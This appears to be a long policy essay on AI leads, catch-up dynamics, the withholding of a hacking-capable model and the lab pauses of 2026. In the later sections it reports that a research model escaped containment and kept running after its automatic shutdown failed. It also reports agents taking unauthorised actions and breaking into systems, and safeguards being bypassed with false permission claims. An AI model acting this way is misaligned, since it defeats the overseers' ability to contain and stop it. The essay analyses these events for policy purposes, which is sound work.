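T* = lag × ln(1/(1 − s))/s

With a six-month lag, the follower catches up in 6.7 months if s is 20 per cent, 8.3 months if it is 50 per cent and 15 months if it is 90 per cent. So diffusion gives the leader much extra time only if it accounts for most of the follower's progress. Steady supplies from America, such as smuggled chips, don't count towards s. If 20 per cent of China's progress were homegrown, 30 per cent came from such supplies and 50 per cent came from distillation and theft, China would catch up in only 8.3 months, even though 80 per cent of its progress came from the US.

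Estimates of Chinese compute suggest that 12 months is too long. In the fuller model, the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed when their models are equally capable. Gan notes that this is what a follower could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. But Parrack estimates that a Chinese lab has more than a quarter of the compute of a leading American one, and that its research is about 53 per cent as fast. Gan also ran the model with stronger followers, all of them six months behind at the start:

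| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Diffusion share at the start | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months |

Parrack's 53 per cent falls between the last two rows, so the catch-up time would be about seven months, barely longer than the lag. Gan treats the leader and follower as generic roles and doesn't claim that the numbers describe China. Parrack's figure is also a guess, and it may overestimate Chinese labs because it assumes that their methods are as good as American ones. Still, anyone who applies the 12 months to China has to explain why Chinese labs would get so little research out of their chips.

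The disagreement matters more for long slowdowns than for short ones. Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027. Their sample company now uses 64 per cent. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the cap would cut the company's speed to a little under half. Suppose the company starts six units ahead. After a year it would lead by about three units if the follower's own research speed is 0.204, as in the worked example, and by two if it is 0.53. After two years the leads would be 2.3 and 0.4 units. The faster follower would take the lead some months later, but the slower one never would.

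Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay by about a year the "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress once AI does most AI research. At half speed, a year's delay takes roughly two years to build up, so whether the United States was still ahead after those two years could depend on how strong Chinese research was.

### What followers learn from

The formula assumes that diffusion depends on the gap between the follower and the leader's best model. This assumption fits espionage, which can reach work inside the company. But distillation depends on the models customers can use, and *America First* points out that companies can release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal research nearly as much.

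Suppose the leader in the example stops releasing models but continues its research at full speed. If the follower learns only from released models, it takes 12 months to reach the last one. By then the leader is 12 units ahead instead of six, and the gap is growing by 0.8 units a month. If the follower learns from the leader's internal work through spies and former employees, the gap stays at six units despite the freeze.

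A slowdown in research works in both cases, though it takes longer if the leader has better models waiting for release. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown by the US alone to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

Gan's assumption that diffusion fades as the gap closes is more doubtful, and it is the only reason the follower in the model takes longer than six months to catch up. If the follower could copy at a constant speed until it drew level, it would take six months regardless of how much of its progress came from copying.

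Distillation plausibly helps a follower less as it catches up, since a student model gains less as it approaches its teacher. The East German evidence suggests the opposite for espionage, because stolen information helped most in the industries closest to the West German level. Stolen methods can also remain useful to the follower after the leader stops advancing.

The model also fixes the follower's research effort in advance. A real government that saw its rival stop might spend far more in the hope of overtaking it, or might take the chance to slow down too.

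### Growing compute

In the constant-speed version, the follower's research never gets faster. In the fuller version, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower whose share of compute stays the same therefore doubles its research speed in a year, even if its AI does not improve. The 12-month catch-up time already includes this growth for a follower that starts chasing on the day the leader stops.

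A longer pause can let a follower catch up faster, even if the capability gap stays the same. Gan calculates that if both sides stopped research on new capabilities but kept adding chips, a follower that then resumed alone would need 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. The longer an agreement to pause lasted, the less time each side would therefore have to respond if the other broke it.

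A leader can gain time by slowing either the follower's own research or diffusion. In the fuller model:

| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Follower's own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

Halving diffusion adds about three months here, compared with four in the constant-speed version, because the follower's own research accelerates during the extra time.

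tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and looks fixable. Gan's formulas support this if diffusion is as important as the 12-month figure implies. A 10 per cent cut in diffusion and a 10 per cent cut in own research then each add about 0.6 months, so the leader should choose whichever is easier. If diffusion accounts for only half of the follower's progress, the cut in own research still adds 0.6 months but the cut in diffusion adds little more than 0.2. Restricting chips would then deserve more of the effort.

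### When AI speeds up AI research

A month of lead matters more when progress is faster. Gan's fuller model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from one to the other in 18 months, another figure from the AI Futures Project. By the end, research with the same compute is ten times as fast as at the beginning.

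The leader covers only about a tenth of the distance in the first six months and about seven-tenths in the last six. If a follower stayed six months behind throughout, the capability gap would grow from small to very large. Near the end, the leader could have a system better than any human scientist while the follower had a helpful research assistant.

The larger gap would not necessarily take longer to close, because the follower's models also speed up its research as they improve. Gan shows that with no diffusion, a follower six months behind with half the leader's compute needs six months to reach the level at which the leader stopped, however strongly AI speeds up research. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because at each stage it has more chips than the leader had six months earlier. So faster progress makes the lead more valuable but does not lengthen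 the time a leader can pause before the follower catches up.

Some proposals would slow this acceleration directly. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might be allowed to use an AI system for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

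Under that second rule, a leader with a six-month lead would do its research with nine-month-old AI, while followers used newer models about as good as the leader's were six months ago. The followers would have better AI for research than the leader, though fewer chips to run it on. In Gan's simulations, a rule of this kind keeps the leader in front, but at one point the follower is only 3.9 months from catching up. When the leader moves at full speed, the catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months. Limiting the leader's monthly risk cuts that minimum to 1.5 months, because it slows the leader most towards the end, when its models are most dangerous and the follower is gaining quickly.

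The Institute for Progress concluded in 2026 that empirical evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that nobody understands well how much this automation would speed up AI capabilities.

### Leads that become permanent

In Gan's constant-speed model the gap always settles at some level, because diffusion gets stronger as the gap widens. A lead that helps the leader move faster could overcome this. Suppose each extra unit of lead adds β units a month to the leader's speed advantage. The gap then changes by

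dG/dt = c + (β − δ)·G

where c is the part of the speed advantage that doesn't depend on the gap. If β is smaller than δ, the gap settles as before. If β is larger and the leader starts far enough ahead, the gap grows faster and faster. With δ at 0.133, the threshold is an extra 0.133 units a month for each unit of lead. Blocking diffusion lowers the threshold, so security measures that protect a temporary lead also make a permanent one more likely.

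Tobias Sytsma of RAND studies this possibility with a more detailed economic model in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The title is Sytsma's term for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer seriously compete. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI adoption, hardware and, in some versions, capital.

A lead can reinforce itself through faster AI research, the data and experience gained from wide use, and profits that pay for more chips. The last two don't require an intelligence explosion, so a country could gain a lasting advantage even if AI were only moderately useful for AI research.

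In some of Sytsma's simulations, diffusion or the difficulty of expanding investment quickly makes the economies converge again. In others, the feedback passes a threshold and a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. Sytsma finds that followers have a much better chance of preventing this if they act while the gap is small. They can often delay or avoid dominance that comes from wide use and reinvestment, but they can rarely stop an intelligence explosion once it is under way.

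If a leader near such a threshold slowed its research for a few months, it could lose far more than a few months of its lead. Followers would also have the strongest reason to race when the leader slowed down, because it would be their best chance to stay in contention. But a leader that cut research and sold more AI instead, as Larsen and Dean propose, would weaken the first kind of feedback and strengthen the other two.

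Sytsma's model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people can deploy it reliably, with no misuse, alignment failures or loss of control. It therefore leaves out the risks that are the reason for slowing down. The model can help estimate what a leader might lose by slowing down, but not the value of the safety work that the leader could do in the meantime.

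## What defenders gain when a dangerous model is withheld

When a leading developer withholds a dangerous model, defenders gain time until somebody else releases an equivalent. They can use that time to repair the weaknesses that such a model would help attackers exploit. A lead of a few months may be enough if defenders can work that fast.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this period an "adaptation buffer". She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

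Toner thinks governments can't keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists for long by watching AI developers. They can watch the few developers able to train the best model of the day, because that takes enormous amounts of compute. But terrorists need only a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

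The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Delaying open release lengthens the buffer, as does better testing, which lets people forecast the ability earlier. Defenders can do much of their work in that time without AI, such as training the staff of power companies, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm that a given level of diffusion causes, as well as trying to limit diffusion.

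Toner doubts that buffers would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years. She also doesn't apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to those.

### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in stages in 2019. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February, it released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

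Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a full-size replication of GPT-2 for anyone to download on 22 August 2019, 189 days after OpenAI announced the model. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released its own full version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay helped or that the danger was always small. Researchers used the delay to study how to detect machine-written text, but defenders could do little to fix society's vulnerability to fake news, which can't be corrected the way a programmer fixes a bug.

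### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Software flaws suit an adaptation buffer much better, because a repair can remove a particular flaw for good. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By the time of the announcement, many partners had been using the model for several weeks.

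Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem.

The buffer ended in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What became available | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model with similar hacking ability | Less than a month |
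| June | Claude Fable 5, a public model based on Mythos, with safeguards | 2 months |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3, announced by Z.ai and offered to selected security partners | 4 months |
| Late August | GLM-5.3's weights, free to download | Just under 5 months |

GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Only Mythos Preview completed a second, harder simulation.

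Open models took longer. Neither GLM-5.2 in June nor Kimi K3 in July matched the newest closed models at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the later GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but came third behind them on a test of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

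At the end of September, Anthropic researchers wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview but not level with it. Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months on its broader cyber index, which would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from the start of the year, before Mythos Preview. Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the buffer for building exploits, but the buffer may have been longer for hacking as a whole.

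### What got fixed

Partners fixed many flaws in their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal credit to the new model and to better techniques for directing AI models and filtering out their false alarms.

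Anthropic reported in its first update on the project that by 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told the maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed only 75.

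The main limit on repairs was people's time. Someone has to reproduce and report each flaw, then write and test a fix, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. So defenders could have made some of the repairs without Mythos Preview, and access to it didn't help much where nobody had time to act on what it found.

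Critics doubted that the project was achieving much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. The complaint about details was fair, but Anthropic had a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret. His claim about the model is harder to defend if it is extended from finding flaws to hacking as a whole, because AISI found that Mythos could complete attacks that no earlier model had.

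Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. By then the count of possible flaws had reached 26,153. Anthropic had reported about a tenth of them to maintainers, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, which Garrity couldn't reconcile with the ledger. Among flaws with ratings from both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

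Even 421 fixes would be under 2 per cent of the total, but that figure makes the project look worse than it was, because many of the 26,153 flaws were minor or unchecked. The ledger also can't include everything the partners did. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox after finding them while testing Mythos Preview, which is more than all the fixes the ledger lists. Still, the number of open-source repairs is small for five months of work. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, does not dispute that AI is very useful for finding them.

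### Fixes that attackers can read

A security fix protects users only once they receive it. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to attack the version people were still running. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

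Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, though the Epoch AI team spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox experiments. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed. The most recent attacks relied on a previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the team reported it.

Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview could turn published fixes into exploits. By the autumn, anyone could use an ability that Anthropic had kept from the public in the spring. Defenders who publish thousands of fixes are therefore also giving attackers clues about how to exploit older versions. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 built its exploits in under two days.

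### Whom withholding delays

When a developer withholds a model, attackers and defenders wait different lengths of time for a substitute. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, distil the model or build its own, while a small hospital can do none of these. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this difference makes withholding counterproductive.

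Commey divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers and defenders. Each sophisticated adversary or defender has a constant chance of obtaining a substitute, at a rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If the developer withholds the model, the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release gives everybody the model at once, so it adds

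q·e^(−λt)

to a group's expected capability at that date, where q is how useful the model is to that group.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, when a model is withheld, sophisticated adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for the capability and defenders wait 1.43 years. After a year, release would have raised the chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders, so withholding would have held back the defenders more. But an opportunistic attacker, such as a petty criminal, who has almost no other way to get such a model gains almost the full benefit from release. This is the main reason that withholding can still be right when the most capable adversaries get the capability anyway.

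A developer can also give selected defenders a head start before public release, much as Anthropic did. This works only if they put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the release. The chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate per year at which defenders deploy protection, λ is now the sophisticated adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. If adversaries need six months on average, the formula gives:

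| Average time to deploy protection | Two-week head start | Five-month head start | No release at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20% | 72% | 75% |
| 12 months | 4% | 24% | 33% |

Slow defenders gain little even if the developer never releases the model, because adversaries find a substitute before the repairs are finished. Faster repairs help these defenders much more than a longer restriction does. The two-week column roughly matches what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, giving vetted security partners two weeks with the model before it published the weights, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

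Commey then compared the total benefits and harms of four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, lasting restriction in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted open weights in 7 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges for the inputs, the share for lasting restriction rises to 32 per cent.

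Withholding works best when opportunistic attackers would do a lot of damage, capable adversaries can't quickly get a substitute, and the losses from release would be permanent. In the quarter of cases with the most opportunistic misuse, lasting restriction came out best 38 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent in the quarter with the least. For a head start to help, the selected defenders must also look after much of the exposed software and work fast.

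### Applying the conditions to Mythos

Opportunistic misuse was a serious danger in the Mythos case. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older closed models. He gave them vague instructions and said he had permission, and in more than 1,000 sessions they flagged only ten requests. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world where everybody has access to something like Mythos. He is probably right in the long run, but the break-ins also show how much an unskilled attacker gains from an available model, which is a good reason to keep a much stronger one from him for a few months.

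The other conditions are less clear. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether a hostile state already had tools as good as Mythos Preview in April. If one did, withholding the model made no difference to that state and could only deprive defenders of it. The selected defenders could protect many other people, because everyone who uses Firefox or Windows benefits when its maker repairs it. Repairs were fast in the defenders' own software but slow in open-source projects.

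On balance, Anthropic was right not to publish the weights in April. Publishing them would have given the model to any criminal who wanted it before most of the repairs existed, and nobody could have taken it back. It is less clear how long Anthropic should have kept the model from paying customers. Selling it generally without adequate safeguards would have carried much of the same danger, and Anthropic said in May that no company had strong enough safeguards. By June, Anthropic believed it had them. A longer restriction would then have protected fewer people, because GPT-5.5 already existed and an open equivalent was less than three months away.

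Keeping defenders out also had drawbacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's security team asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as arguing that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos replies that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

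When an ability is new and dangerous, Papadatos has the stronger argument, because open release helps attackers immediately and defenders only after they have made repairs. Delangue's argument gets stronger once attackers have an equivalent model anyway. The developer jyn credits Glasswing with a lot of good but thinks that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, day and night. Withholding a better model from a hospital no longer protects it from an attacker who has Flash.

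Defenders can also get access without a public release. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access for verified security professionals that block fewer of their requests, and Commey suggests an emergency service for teams responding to a live attack. Commey warns that a company can profit from selling restricted access whether or not the restriction still protects anyone. To judge when the restriction should end, outsiders would need to know how quickly defenders are deploying repairs and how soon attackers could find a substitute.

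## What happened when leaders held back

Anthropic lost some sales by withholding Mythos Preview, but it stayed at the frontier because its researchers kept working. A few governments and companies have gone further and stopped developing a technology, or seriously considered stopping. Two Cold War halts lasted long enough for rivals to respond, and historians have argued for decades about a third halt that never happened. Most of the AI cases date from 2026 and lasted only weeks.

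### The hydrogen bomb debate

After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the United States had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The scientists who advised its Atomic Energy Commission met that October under Robert Oppenheimer and unanimously opposed a crash programme. Six of the eight members present thought the country should never build such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They argued that monitors could detect a test from far away, so the pledge would need no inspectors, and that American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if a country broke it. President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb anyway in January 1950.

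Herbert York became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952. In *The Advisors* (1976), he considered what would have happened if the United States had held off on developing the hydrogen bomb until August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its power from fusion. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did, and the Americans would have had one at around the same time.

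A rough calculation gives a similar result. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's decision to their first two-stage test. If they had started in August 1953 and worked at the same speed, they would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviets. York thought the delay would have been safe because the Americans would have kept improving their ordinary atomic bombs. In November 1952 they tested a 500-kiloton one, more than 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. By 1955 they had over 2,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviets had about 200.

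York knew in hindsight when the Soviets succeeded. In January 1950, nobody in Washington knew when that would happen, and nobody had yet thought of the design that eventually worked. If a Soviet physicist had thought of it in 1951, waiting until 1953 could have left the United States years behind.

Historians also disagree about whether the Soviets would have held back in return. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, argued in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that Truman should at least have explored an agreement before deciding. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and continued work on the bomb. Sakharov is the better witness here, since he had been working on the bomb since 1948, well before Truman's decision. But York's argument doesn't depend on Soviet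 restraint, because it relies on the leader having another large advantage to fall back on, much as Parrack's argument for slowing AI relies on the American advantage in chips.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American research to defence and ordered the stockpile destroyed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons for all its members, opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union was among its main sponsors.

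The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1973 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the centre of the programme and worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax. Tens of thousands of people took part. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

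The Americans therefore lost their lead completely and didn't know it for most of two decades. Losing it did them little military harm because they still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which had also made the lead easy to give up. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes how Nixon's advisers came to see germ weapons as unreliable in battle and dangerous mainly as a cheap option that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to pursue. Few people would say that frontier AI is of little use to the leading country and dangerous mainly as a cheap option for poorer ones.

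Historians have offered several explanations for the Soviet decision. One is that Moscow didn't believe Nixon. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed the Soviets false stories of a continuing secret American programme. If the Soviets believed these stories, the deception undermined American restraint. Igor Domaradsky, who worked in the Soviet programme, gave another explanation. He recalled that leading biologists had persuaded the government to back it as a way to exploit the new science of genetic engineering. Both explanations could be true. The Soviet Union had also worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, so it might have continued whatever Nixon did.

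### The Soviet test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times. The Americans carried out about 25 tests in the meantime, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987.

The Reagan administration said it would not stop testing because it needed tests to develop new weapons and check old ones, and because it did not think it could verify a ban. It also pointed out that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests, so they lost little by stopping for a while.

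This was restraint between near equals rather than by a leader. Neither side gained a noticeable military advantage from it, and both already had far more warheads than they could use. The main benefit was better verification. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismologists and their instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet officials had refused that kind of access for decades.

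Sceptics call Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests propaganda, but Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) credits Soviet and Western scientists with persuading him to adopt it against the wishes of his own military. Both accounts could be right, since people in Moscow may have had different motives. The moratorium failed to achieve its immediate aim of a joint halt, which came only in the early 1990s, after the Cold War had ended.

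An earlier attempt had worked somewhat better. The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958 but resumed that autumn because the Americans and British had kept testing. All three then stopped for nearly three years, until the Soviets resumed in 1961.

### The first Claude

The longest known voluntary delay by a frontier AI company was Anthropic's delay of the first version of Claude, which it finished in the summer of 2022. In 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had about 100 million users within roughly two months. Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023.

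Anthropic lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot and spent years behind OpenAI in sales. It probably didn't lose a lead in capability, because OpenAI had finished its own model, GPT-4, by the summer of 2022 and was testing it privately. The delay didn't slow the rest of the field either, and may only have changed which company started the boom.

### The pauses of 2026

The steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026 had quite different causes:

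| Step | What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Break-in at Hugging Face; signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents with its agents |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its strongest models | About six days from the announcement | A model got out of its test environment |
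| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did badly in safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own choice |
| Anthropic, November | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | First 14 days after training | Anthropic's own choice |

Incidents forced leaders to hold back in the first three cases. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was only partly voluntary, since the company chose to act on its tests but could hardly have ignored them after the summer's events. Only Anthropic's two steps in November were fully voluntary.

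OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first pause. On 7 August, OpenAI had decided that its coming Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which under its own rules requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company isolated its training computers from the internet more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", though smaller training runs continued throughout.

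Anthropic first responded publicly that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents made public in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The two companies' pauses therefore probably overlapped, and if so neither could gain much on the other.

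OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its pause. Willison (2026) quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, which scored the model at 61, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. It also trailed Meta's new model, Muse Spark 1.3. A two-week pause can't explain much of the five-point gap. The launch shows that a pause in training need not affect a company's releases much, since products due within weeks are usually almost finished.

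The second pause was more serious because it followed a failure of the safeguards that OpenAI had just strengthened. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and planned a new run.

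KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. It restarted on 1 October with no internet access for frontier training. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI did real security work during the pause, but the pause was too short to finish it.

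During the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

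Rivals kept releasing models in those weeks. DemandSphere, a company that logs model releases, added three open-weight entries from Europe and America on 8 October, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind the American frontier on Epoch AI's index, about the usual gap. If Chinese developers gained anything from OpenAI's troubles, it was too little to measure.

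### Whether the pauses cost any speed

Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release. He argues that a steadier pace might have avoided these setbacks and let the company finish sooner, despite a slower start. On that view, restraint might delay the leader little or not at all.

This is plausible for accidents that more careful engineering would have prevented. OpenAI had to redo work in the autumn that it could have done before the summer. But the August pause did not prevent the September escape, so slowing down doesn't reliably avoid setbacks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, said companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, not ad hoc ones.

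Anthropic's delay is a better test, because no accident forced it. The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and improve the next model's alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security, and over 100 more were moving, according to Parekh. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, so investors didn't seem to mind.

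Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the pause for their later training, as it might have done anyway. The Reagan administration had raised a similar doubt about Gorbachev's moratorium. Another reader replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers are some evidence that the slowdown is real, because they are expensive and would be hard to fake without employees noticing.

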